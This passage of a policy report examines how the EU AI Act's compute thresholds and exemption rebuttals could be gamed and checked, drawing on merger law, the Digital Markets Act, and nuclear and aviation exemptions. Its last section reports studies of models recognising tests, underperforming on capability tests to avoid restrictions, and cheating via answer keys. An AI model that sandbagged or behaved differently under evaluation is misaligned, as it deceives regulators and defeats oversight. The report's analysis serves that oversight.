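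The ban would fail for most open models. Suppose Model B's developer publishes the parameters, and a stranger downloads them a year later and trains them further. The two have no arrangement, and each only wanted to build a good product.

### Merger filings

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies before large acquisitions and wait for clearance. Under Rule 801.90 of the Federal Trade Commission (2010), if the parties use a device "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act, the agencies ignore the device and apply the Act to the substance of the transaction.

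In the rule's example, a company sells a chain of twenty hardware stores through five contracts of $12 million each, signed on five successive days. Each contract is below the $50 million filing threshold, but the total is $60 million. Because the parties apparently made five contracts to avoid filing, the agencies treat them as one sale. Under an equivalent AI rule, regulators would compare a whole training run with the threshold, even if the developer had divided it.

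The agencies still have to prove purpose, but FTC staff have defined it in a way that makes it easier to prove. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, quotes the staff's test, which is whether the benefit that motivates a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. The FTC stresses that delay counts as much as avoidance. In 2016 Toshiba needed money before its financial year ended, so Canon paid $6.1 billion for options on its medical business before filing. The staff accepted that Toshiba's need might be legitimate, but the company got the money early only because the filing came late. Toshiba and Canon settled for $2.5 million each.

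Applied to AI, this test would catch a developer that split a run to launch sooner without the evaluations that the heavier duties require, even if it had a good commercial reason to hurry. It wouldn't catch Model C's developer, whose benefit was a better model. It also wouldn't catch a developer that trained in two stages because chips were scarce, since that benefit is unrelated to notification.

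HSF Kramer reads the avoidance rules more narrowly than the agencies might. In its view, companies that price a deal just below the threshold break no rule, even if they do so expressly to avoid filing, because they really have bought less. By the same reasoning, a developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has not evaded the rule, because it really has trained a smaller model, which is one of the effects to expect from a threshold. This seems right for a single run but is less persuasive for the one-third rule, where stopping at 32% can leave a model above 10^25 FLOP with nobody responsible for it.

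HSF Kramer also defends Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025. Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its key staff, so it didn't have to file. Two senators suggested that this was avoidance, but the firm replies that Groq still exists and operates, and can license its technology to others. An AI laboratory could make the same kind of deal for Model B by licensing the parameters and hiring the team that trained them. That team would then continue its work, but a rule based on ownership would treat the laboratory as an unrelated company.

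The companies settled in every case that HSF Kramer describes in detail, so these cases are a poor guide to how a court would decide a borderline case.

### The Digital Markets Act

Article 13 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act is the closest model for the AI Act, because the European Commission enforces both. The Digital Markets Act puts duties on "gatekeepers", very large online platforms that it identifies partly by numerical thresholds. Article 13(1) forbids a company to split its services "in order to circumvent" those thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a company that does so. Under Article 13(2), the Commission can demand the information it considers necessary as soon as it suspects such splitting.

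The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models contain no such clause. Copying the clause would help against a developer that divided its own work, but the Commission would still need to prove the developer's purpose. The ban also applies only to a single undertaking. Unrelated companies that build on open parameters aren't dividing their own work, so the ban would again not cover Model C.

For companies already designated as gatekeepers, Article 13(4) drops the purpose test and bans any behaviour that "undermines effective compliance" with their duties. Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, propose three steps for applying it:

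1. Work out which effects the duty is meant to achieve or prevent.
2. Find the actual or likely effects of the suspicious practice.
3. Decide whether they are equivalent, in light of the duty's aims.

They apply this to the rule that a platform may not stop businesses from offering lower prices elsewhere. Pushing businesses that do so down the platform's search results has much the same effect as forbidding the lower prices, so it is circumvention. If the platform instead starts earning money from advertising, it has changed its business model, and they wouldn't treat that as circumvention even if the change was a reaction to the law.

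The same steps could work for compute. The EU threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so the Commission would test whether Model C is as capable as models that crossed the threshold in one training run. A developer that moved from large training runs to small models that reason for longer would resemble the platform that switched to advertising, and the Commission should respond by changing the threshold or designating the model.

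Franck and Peitz concede that the third step is partly a value judgement, which makes it risky as a basis for fines. The Digital Markets Act limits this risk by applying the broad test only to companies that the Commission has already identified. An AI law could similarly apply an effect test to developers that already have a systemic-risk model and a purpose test to everyone else. For Model C, the Commission can already use its power to designate individual models without proving avoidance.

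### Checking the declared total

All these rules depend on reliable compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, finds that the EU, US and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

The AI Office can at least ask for documents. Erben and colleagues note that every provider of a general-purpose model, even one below 10^25 FLOP, must document its training compute, training time and energy use. Officials could use both companies' records to add up Model C's total training compute. But if Model B qualifies for the open-source exemption, the record officials need most may not exist, although the Commission still expects developers to estimate their compute.

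Officials can compare a developer's hardware estimate with its architecture estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer whose chips performed 1.4 × 10^25 operations could therefore report 8 × 10^24 without arousing suspicion. Officials can also compare the estimates with energy use, which roughly indicates how many chips ran and for how long. All the figures still come from the developer, so a consistent set of false ones would pass these checks.

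Chip records can also make an honest developer look dishonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. The Commission doesn't count recomputation, so officials should ask about it before treating such a gap as evidence of a false declaration.

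Another check is to estimate a model's compute from its test scores and see whether the scores seem too high for the declared total. Erben and colleagues suggest it for spot checks on models clearly below the threshold. It would now raise many false alarms because developers gain so much ability from post-training and better data.

### Records held by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep billing records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a provider could apply the hardware formula to each customer and check the total against the chip-hours it billed. If Model C's developer rented 1,024 H100 chips for 66 days at 50% utilisation, the provider would calculate 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and bill about 1.6 million chip-hours.

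These records are harder to falsify than a developer's own report, but Erben and colleagues list some limits. The total compute recorded is only an upper bound on what any one training run used. A developer can use several cloud providers, or belong to the same group as its provider. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' cooperation. They suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud provider for records to prove compliance. A developer with something to hide wouldn't volunteer, but this version would suit Model A's developer, which wants the Commission to believe its file.

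*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to find split runs. Cloud providers would flag any job that might be training, based on its total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between machines. They would then add up the compute used by a customer's successive jobs, and by simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, and refer the customer for inspection if the total passed the legal threshold. A developer could disguise a job by adding other activity, but this wouldn't reduce the compute that training needs.

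They infer that detection is "likely feasible" from assumptions, and they report no trial on real workloads. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the largest runs, that providers verify customers' identities, and that providers share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. They say this sharing is only partly in place. They find that the method fails in one case, when the parts of a run exchange almost no data. More generally, training spread over many small sites is harder to observe.

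The method could also flag too many customers at the EU's lower threshold. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that nobody could train a covered model undetected in less than three or four years. For 10^25 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which roughly 210 H100 chips reach at half their peak speed. Under the procedure as written, speed alone is enough to refer a customer, so inspectors would visit many companies doing ordinary work.

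The procedure would also miss Model C, because it adds up jobs for each customer, and Model C's two developers are different customers with separate, lawful accounts. Billing records don't show that one company's training began with the other's parameters. To connect the two training runs, cloud providers would have to ask customers which model they were starting from, and regulators would need the compute figure for that model.

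### Staff reports

Employees may know things that chip records don't show, including why a company divided a run. Their evidence is therefore especially useful for a purpose test. For example, an engineer might have a message in which a manager asked the team to stop at 32% of the original compute and let a partner do the rest.

Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches, and suggest confidential channels for staff of both developers and cloud providers. The directive may offer little protection to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer retaliates there. Staff also see only their own company's part of the work, so an employee of Model C's developer might not know how much compute Model B took.

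### What the hardware can show

Measuring compute on the chip would avoid many of these problems, but it isn't ready. Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable now, though each provider sees only its own customers and no private data centres. Software that recognises training from power and network data has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but its counters were built for debugging and aren't tamper-resistant. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so regulators can't plan on them before the early 2030s.

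*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that measured chips from outside, recording 23.4 hours of the electric current that GPUs drew while idle, answering requests and training. A monitor that had learned only the permitted activities, idling and answering requests, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each of Model A's 4,096 chips had its own monitor with that false-alarm rate, inspectors would get about 465 false alarms an hour, so they would need to combine signals across chips.

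The monitor also has to learn from honest recordings. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the permitted work, the monitor can miss later training with no sign of a fault. It detects whether training is happening, but doesn't count the operations or identify whose model is being trained. It could therefore test a company's claim that a cluster only serves customers, but it couldn't measure Model C's total.

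Inspectors would need access to the machines to install such equipment. Under the Digital Markets Act, Commission officials can enter a company's premises, examine its records and seal them. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and access to a model, but it doesn't appear to include a comparable power to inspect a model provider's data centre.

Since measurements will be imperfect for years, officials could start checking models well below the legal threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding a buffer, for example by starting checks at half the main threshold, which in the EU would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Model B's developer would then have to support its 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP figure with cloud or energy records, but would not take on the heavier duties. Model C's developer used only 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP itself, so it would still fall below the level for checks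 unless the law also counted the training it had inherited.

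## How other fields judge exemption requests

Once a model's compute is verified to be above the threshold, an official still has to decide whether to exempt it. The AI Office has published no such decisions. The European Commission has decided about a dozen similar cases under the Digital Markets Act, the source of the test in the AI guidelines. US nuclear and aviation authorities have granted exemptions for decades.

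### Rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act defines a gatekeeper as a company that has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and holds an entrenched position. Because these qualities are hard to measure, Article 3(2) presumes them when the company and its service are large enough. The company must have EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, three years in a row.

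A company that meets the Digital Markets Act's thresholds must notify the European Commission within two months. Under Article 3(5), it can include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it exceptionally isn't a gatekeeper despite its size. The Act gives the Commission 45 working days from a complete notification to respond. If the arguments don't "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the company is a gatekeeper, the Commission can reject them and designate it. If they do, the Commission can open a market investigation. SCL's *European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act* reports that this should take no more than five months. The Commission also accepts some rebuttals immediately, when the evidence is already conclusive.

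| Service | Commission's first answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Accepted the arguments | Left out, September 2023 |
| Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Opened an investigation | Left out, February 2024 |
| Apple's iMessage | Opened an investigation | Left out, February 2024 |
| TikTok | Rejected the arguments | Designated, September 2023 |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Accepted the arguments | Left out, February 2026 |

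The European Commission's *Case DMA.100038 Samsung* (2023) has the most useful reasoning for AI. Samsung's browser had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the presumption applied. But it accounted for only 3.67% of web page views in Europe, compared with about 60% for Google's Chrome and 20% for Apple's Safari, and its share was shrinking. It also ran on Google's browser engine, so Samsung didn't control how web pages appeared. Model A's developer would similarly argue that the model is large in absolute terms but weak next to the leaders.

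Microsoft's evidence for Edge was similar. Edge had 5.8% of browser use, by Microsoft's figures, and also ran on Google's engine. The European Commission's *Commission decision opening a market investigation* (2023) found these arguments strong enough to investigate but not to accept outright. Microsoft also owned Windows, Bing and an advertising business, and officials wanted to know whether the services strengthened one another. Five months later they concluded that Edge, Bing and the advertising business were not important gateways. Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek*, a legal commentary, notes that companies can raise wider questions in an investigation than in the first round.

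Article 52 of the AI Act has no such middle stage. The Commission can evaluate a model before answering, but the Act only describes accepting or rejecting the provider's arguments. An investigation with a deadline would suit a close case like Model B after its further training.

### ByteDance's challenge

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, agreed that it met the thresholds, since TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, but it raised three objections to the presumption. First, it argued that its market value came mainly from China and its EU turnover was low. Second, TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, and many of its users also used those networks. Third, it was a challenger, and Meta and Google had already copied it with Reels and Shorts. The Commission rejected all three objections without an investigation.

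The General Court upheld the designation on 17 July 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), summarises its reasons. The court found that ByteDance's market value and TikTok's many EU users together showed that the company could make money from those users, even if it hadn't yet done so on a large scale. TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, young people spent more time on it than on other networks, and it had strengthened its position after the rival products appeared. The court also found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but none that changed the result.

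The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) also requires a company seeking an investigation to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, though not to disprove it conclusively. The court rejected ByteDance's argument that raising doubts should be enough, because the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard. A company can use non-numerical evidence if it relates directly to the thresholds, but arguments about market definition or the efficiency of its conduct don't count.

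Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that meets the "manifestly" standard may get only an investigation, whereas in the AI Act guidelines the same word seems to decide the final outcome. Samsung avoided an investigation because its arguments went further and "clearly and comprehensively" showed that its browser wasn't a gateway. Model A's developer could therefore argue that a high degree of plausibility is enough for acceptance, and the Commission could reply that it requires evidence as strong as Samsung's. The developer has the better reading of the guidelines, but it would be safer to prepare for the stricter one.

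ByteDance has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At the hearing on 12 May 2026, it argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not prove it wrong (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). Its lawyer claimed that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also use other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer answered that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok.

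On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. Judges follow such opinions in around four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. The judges don't appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the standard could still change.

### Who can go to court, and how a service gets out

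Rivals can challenge a decision to leave a service out of the Digital Markets Act. Opera, which makes a competing browser, sued over the decision on Edge, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026) reports that the court accepted its right to sue but ruled against it. A competitor of Model A's developer might now try the same. It would probably find this harder, because the Act exists partly to protect competing businesses, while the systemic-risk rules protect the public. The ruling gives campaign groups little help.

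A company that has escaped designation can't go to court just because it dislikes the Commission's reasoning. Apple asked the court to overturn the Commission's description of iMessage as a messaging service covered by the Act. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Joined Cases T-1079/23, T-1080/23* (2026) explains that the case was inadmissible because iMessage had no duties under the Act. If the same approach applied to AI, a developer whose rebuttal succeeded couldn't sue over the compute total or test scores in the Commission's reasons.

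Getting a designation removed can be slow. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace and asked the European Commission in March 2024 to take the service off the list. The Commission did so in April 2025, after finding that fewer than 10,000 business users remained (European Commission, *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, 2026). In June 2026, almost three years after the original Marketplace designation, the General Court annulled it but left Meta's designation for Messenger in place (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23*, 2026).

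An AI developer can't use Meta's first route. A platform can fall below a threshold by losing users, but a model's cumulative training compute never goes down.

### A closed nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can exempt a plant from individual safety rules. Under 10 CFR 50.12, as it stood when the NRC decided the case below, an exemption had to be lawful, pose no "undue risk to the public health and safety", and be consistent with national defence and security. The NRC also wouldn't consider a request without at least one of these special circumstances:

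- the rule conflicts with another NRC requirement
- applying the rule wouldn't serve its underlying purpose, or isn't necessary to achieve it
- compliance would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule, or far more than similar plants pay
- the exemption brings a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety
- the relief is temporary and the operator has tried in good faith to comply
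- some other important circumstance exists that the NRC didn't consider when it adopted the rule, and an exemption would be in the public interest

High costs could therefore open the door to an exemption, but they couldn't excuse an undue risk.

In March 2014 the energy company Entergy, which was about to close its Vermont Yankee plant, asked to be exempted from most of the rules on emergency planning outside the site. These rules assume a working reactor, whose failure could endanger people miles away. After the shutdown in December 2014, the main remaining danger was the used fuel in the cooling pool, and that fuel gives off less heat every month. Entergy calculated that 15.4 months after the shutdown, the fuel would take at least ten hours to reach 900°C even if it lost all cooling. Workers could use that time to restore cooling, and local authorities could protect residents without a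 special plan.

The NRC agreed in December 2015 that the rules were no longer needed to achieve their purpose, but delayed the exemption until 15 April 2016, when the fuel would be cool enough. Entergy still had to keep an on-site emergency plan and be able to add water to the pool.

Like Model A's operator, Entergy argued that lawmakers wrote the rule for something more dangerous. But Entergy could also rely on safety measures such as pumps and trained staff, without which ten hours would have been much less useful.

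### Camera drones

A company that wants an exemption from US aviation rules has to petition the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under 14 CFR 11.81, the petition must explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole, not just the company. It must also explain why the exemption wouldn't harm safety, or how it would provide at least as much safety as the rule does.

In September 2014 the FAA granted petitions from six film and television production companies that wanted to use small camera drones. The companies asked for relief from rules on pilot certificates, manuals, maintenance and equipment, many of which made little sense for an aircraft with nobody on board. Film crews had often used helicopters for aerial shots, and a light drone carrying no crew or tank of fuel does less damage if it crashes.

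The FAA's exemptions required operators to hold private pilot certificates, keep the drone in sight, inspect it before each flight, fly only within a controlled area on the set and never fly at night. The exemptions expired after two years, so the companies would have had to reapply if the FAA hadn't changed its general rules in the meantime.

### The three procedures compared

| | Digital Markets Act | US nuclear rules | US aviation rules |
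|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | On the company | On the applicant, though the NRC can also act on its own initiative | On the petitioner |
| Do safety measures count? | Not relevant; the test is size and market position | Yes | Yes, and they often become conditions |
| Time limit for a decision | 45 working days, then about five months for an investigation | None in the exemption rule; Vermont Yankee waited 21 months | None in the exemption rule; petitioners should apply 120 days ahead |
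| Publication | Decisions, without confidential parts, and a list of gatekeepers | Exemptions, with reasons | Summaries of many petitions for public comment, and decisions |
| Ending the relief | The Commission checks at least yearly for new gatekeepers | The NRC can change the licence by order | Usually an expiry date, and the FAA can withdraw the exemption earlier |

If the Digital Markets Act's deadline of 45 working days applied to Model A, it would end around 25 May 2027, counted from the developer's notification. That is a few days before the heavier duties begin. The Act also gives designated gatekeepers six months to comply with their main obligations, whereas AI providers get no such period.

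All three regimes publish more than the AI Act requires. The 11-page Samsung letter sets out the company's arguments and the Commission's answers, with business secrets removed. An AI decision would need further cuts, since details of a test for finding security flaws might help attackers, but officials could still publish the scores and the comparison models. The Commission also withholds some documents under the Digital Markets Act. It refused when ByteDance's outside lawyer asked in his own name for documents about the designation, and the General Court dismissed his challenge in February 2026.

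The FAA is also better at correcting mistakes. A petitioner has 60 days to ask it to reconsider a refusal because of an important factual error, a misreading of the law, or a significant new fact that the petitioner can explain not presenting earlier. A similar rule would give Model B's developer a prompt way to challenge a designation based on a faulty security test, and Article 52(5) of the AI Act doesn't provide one.

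How regulators treat safety measures depends on how much an exemption removes. Entergy was excused from some planning duties but remained a licensed operator under NRC inspection, and the film companies had to follow the FAA's conditions. An accepted AI rebuttal ends all the heavier duties at once, and Article 52 doesn't mention conditions. The Commission's refusal to count filters makes sense under such a procedure, but filters could count if the regulator could require and check them.

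### Where AI differs

Nuclear and aviation authorities can draw on long records of failure. Investigators have spent decades working out why aircraft crash, and plant operators report equipment faults to the NRC. Engineers can also calculate how quickly used nuclear fuel heats up. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation of how much a model would help someone attack a hospital's network. Test scores measure what a model can do under test conditions, and reporting of AI incidents is too new to show how often those abilities lead to harm.

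The FAA didn't have a long safety record for commercial camera drones when it granted them exemptions in 2014. It limited the flights to closed sets, where operators could gain experience with little risk to bystanders. An AI regulator could ask for a limited release for the same reason. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the weights after releasing them.

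The aviation test also requires a level of safety to compare against. For many aviation rules, engineers can estimate the likelihood of the accident the rule aims to prevent. The AI Act's heavier duties mostly require work, such as evaluating a model and reducing its risks, and don't set a numerical level of safety. A developer that promised an equal level of safety would first have to get the Commission to agree on what that level was.

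Officials have better data under the Digital Markets Act than under the AI Act. Samsung and Microsoft supported their arguments with figures from StatCounter, a web analytics company that measures browser use across many sites, so officials could compare every browser using one outside source. An AI developer usually runs its own tests and chooses the settings. A mistaken exemption could also do more harm under the AI Act. If Samsung's browser suddenly became popular, the Commission could designate it before much harm was done, but a mistaken exemption for a model that is good at breaking into networks might be discovered only after an attack.

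## Tests for deciding an exemption request

An official deciding Model A's exemption request needs a test to apply. Legislators could choose from at least five, which can lead to different decisions on the same evidence and go wrong in different ways.

| Test | What the developer must prove | How a developer could game it | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model isn't among the most advanced | It scores clearly below a set of leading models | Test it badly, choose flattering benchmarks, add training after the decision | Releasing a model that is dangerous but no longer new |
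| It lacks named dangerous abilities | It stays below a fixed bar on every listed ability | Test narrowly, or remove abilities that a little training restores | Releasing a model with a dangerous ability that nobody listed |
| Safeguards make it equally safe | With its protections on, it poses no more risk than an accepted model | Tune the protections to the test and relax them later | Releasing a dangerous model whose protections fail |
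| The duties cost more than the harm they prevent | The expected harm is smaller than the cost | Inflate the cost and understate the risk | Depends on who has to prove the risk |
| Nobody arranged the training to avoid the rule | It had ordinary reasons for organising the work as it did | Write engineering reasons into the plans | Releasing a dangerous model that nobody meant to split |

### Behind the frontier or below a fixed bar

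The outcome of an EU rebuttal depends mostly on whether the model matches the most advanced ones. Officials can make that comparison without deciding how much ability is dangerous, but the result for a given model can change as the most advanced models improve. The UK AI Security Institute has found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An official who thought that level of skill justified heavy duties for the closed models could soon be exempting equally skilled open models, which anyone can download.

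That makes sense only if criminals can already get something stronger. The strongest models are usually closed, so the better comparison is with the best open model. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to meet their duties, already uses this comparison for one purpose. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, doesn't require a provider to protect a model's parameters against theft if the model is less capable than at least one that is free to download.

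A fixed bar on named abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons, doesn't change as the most advanced models improve. The regulator has to choose the abilities and set the bars, which should be the same for every provider. Providers that follow the code already define measurable levels of ability for each risk, but each defines its own, so a company seeking an exemption could set its bar high enough to qualify.

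Under a capability test, the developer has to show that the model lacks an ability, and a failed attempt to find that ability is only as convincing as the effort behind it. The test can also keep a harmless model under the duties if the regulator leaves the threshold unchanged after defences have improved.

A regulator could require a model to pass both tests, by performing worse overall than the leading models and scoring below the threshold on each named ability. It would then refuse exemptions to a larger number of harmless models, but those are the mistakes that developers will report.

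### Counting safeguards

The Commission does not accept a model's filters or refusals as grounds for exemption. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues instead that the AI Act requires systemic risk as well as high capabilities, and that a highly capable model might not pose systemic risk if, for example, it had near-perfect guardrails.

This reading of the Act has some force, but near-perfect guardrails are rare. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the safeguards would block about 93% of attempts, but an attacker with 50 attempts would still succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

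Safety scores also depend on how testers present the questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. Two models that look equally safe on multiple-choice questions may not be equally safe as agents, so an official would have to test both in the form customers will use.

The code of practice contains a more careful version of this test. A provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if three conditions hold:

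- the provider doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen
- the model scores no higher, apart from a negligible margin, on light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question
- the provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk

The model stays in the systemic-risk class, but its provider can skip independent external evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk, its provider also doesn't have to update its safety report every six months. Model A's developer could therefore have fewer obligations even if its rebuttal failed.

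The provider must know the reference model well, normally because it built the model or has the parameters and other information needed for a full assessment. A company can't rely on a rival's published scores alone, though California's abandoned exemption would have allowed this. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or take on the duties it skipped. The weak point is that a model already on the market before the code appeared can serve as a reference without ever going through the full assessment, as long as the provider has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

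### Weighing cost against harm

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes well-designed regulation as proportionate, with duties that match the risk. A regulator could turn that principle into a formula:

Exempt if p × L < C

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, L is the harm the duties would have prevented if it is dangerous, and C is the cost of complying. All three should cover the same period.

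L is smaller than the total harm because it includes only the harm the duties would prevent. If a dangerous model would cause €5 billion of damage and the duties would prevent a fifth of it, L is €1 billion. With C at €2 million, p must be below 0.2% (€2 million ÷ €1 billion). The limit is 2% if L is €100 million and 0.02% if L is €10 billion.

Officials can rarely estimate p finely enough to tell 0.2% from 1%. If they estimated it by counting past cases, they would need to observe about 1,500 similar models without finding a dangerous one to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% are dangerous. If 0.2% were dangerous, the chance of finding none among 1,500 would be about 5%. There aren't that many comparable models. The code's chairs, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter, cited estimates of hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

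Testing can't easily establish that a model's chance of being dangerous is low enough for an exemption. Suppose 10,000 models apply and 5% of them are dangerous. Testers catch nine out of ten dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 500 dangerous models, 50 pass, along with 9,025 harmless ones. A model that passes still has a 0.55% chance of being dangerous, which is too high to qualify. If only 1% of the applicants are dangerous, the same tests leave a 0.11% chance, and the model qualifies. If the testers then miss two dangerous models in ten instead of one, the chance rises to 0.21%, which is too high again.

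The decision therefore depends on two figures that nobody knows, the share of dangerous models among the applicants and the share of those that testers miss. Experts disagree widely about the first, at least for some risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some experts think it implausible that people could lose control of AI systems, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm could be. The code doesn't require precise figures even from providers of systemic-risk models, who may describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or give a range.

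The compliance cost, C, is uncertain too. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compliance cost estimates for AI laws "notoriously unreliable". A developer can inflate C with a consultant's quote, and an inefficient company would qualify more easily than an efficient one because its costs are higher. Producing the evidence for a request also uses up much of the saving. If the developer spends €1.5 million on tests that the duties would have required anyway, an exemption saves only the remaining €0.5 million, and p must be below 0.05%.

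The formula is still useful when the answer isn't close. If L is only €20 million because stronger models are freely available, p can be as high as 10%, so a rough estimate of p is enough. For severe harms, a regulator could also borrow the rule in US nuclear regulation that bars undue risk regardless of cost.

### Ruling out avoidance

A developer could also have to prove that it didn't split its training to stay below a threshold. Dated training plans, chip contracts and messages between engineers are the best evidence, and officials should compare their dates with the date the developer learned that a duty would apply.

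Testing whether a developer tried to avoid the rule does not measure how dangerous its model is, since an honest company can build a dangerous model. The test works better as a condition for considering a request, because a developer that hid part of its training has given officials a false account of the model they are assessing.

### Why test results understate ability

The first four tests all depend on evaluations, which can understate a model's ability. The simplest reason is that testers make too little effort to draw it out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, that models which fail a task without tools or supporting software often succeed with better support. It concludes that a claim about ability that omits how the testers drew it out is really a claim about a test configuration.

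Models can also recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

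The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't prove that they behave differently because of it. Other experiments provide some evidence that they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of such suspicion on outcomes. In one run, the model guessed that the right answer might be to refuse, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

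Those results concern how safely a model behaves, so they matter most if the regulator counts safeguards. On tests of ability, a model might deliberately underperform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. High scores on an exemption test could likewise lead to restrictions. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the UK institute found models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted. Neither finding shows that models commonly do this unprompted, but a developer that wanted a low score could prompt its model to underperform.

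Reading a model's written reasoning won't reliably show whether it is behaving differently because it recognizes a test. Li and colleagues cite work in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations during training, without ever mentioning a test.

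Evaluations can also overstate a model's capability, for example when the model finds the answer key. The UK institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Model A's developer therefore has its own reason to want someone to read the transcripts.

### What good evidence would include

The code of practice sets standards for evaluating systemic-risk models, and a regulator could apply most of them to exemption requests:

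- testers get the version with the fewest safeguards, so that a refusal doesn't look like a lack of ability
- they use tools, prompts and further training at least as effective as those of likely criminals, and match how customers will use the model
- they have enough time, with at least 20 working days as a suitable period for most risks
- officials receive random samples of the model's answers, which can reveal refusals, software faults and cheating
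- outside evaluators, with no financial or management ties to the developer, run tests of their own

Officials could also check benchmarks with Li and colleagues' tool, which measures how easily models can recognise a given benchmark as a test. A low score on a benchmark that every model recognises deserves less weight than a low score on tasks that look like ordinary work.

Using an independent evaluator removes one motive for a low score but doesn't make the evaluation methods accurate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI auditing as immature and finds that worst-case risks in real use are hard to predict with current methods. Mondaq reports that the AI Office asked providers about independent external evaluations in its August requests, so officials will at least learn how common these evaluations are.

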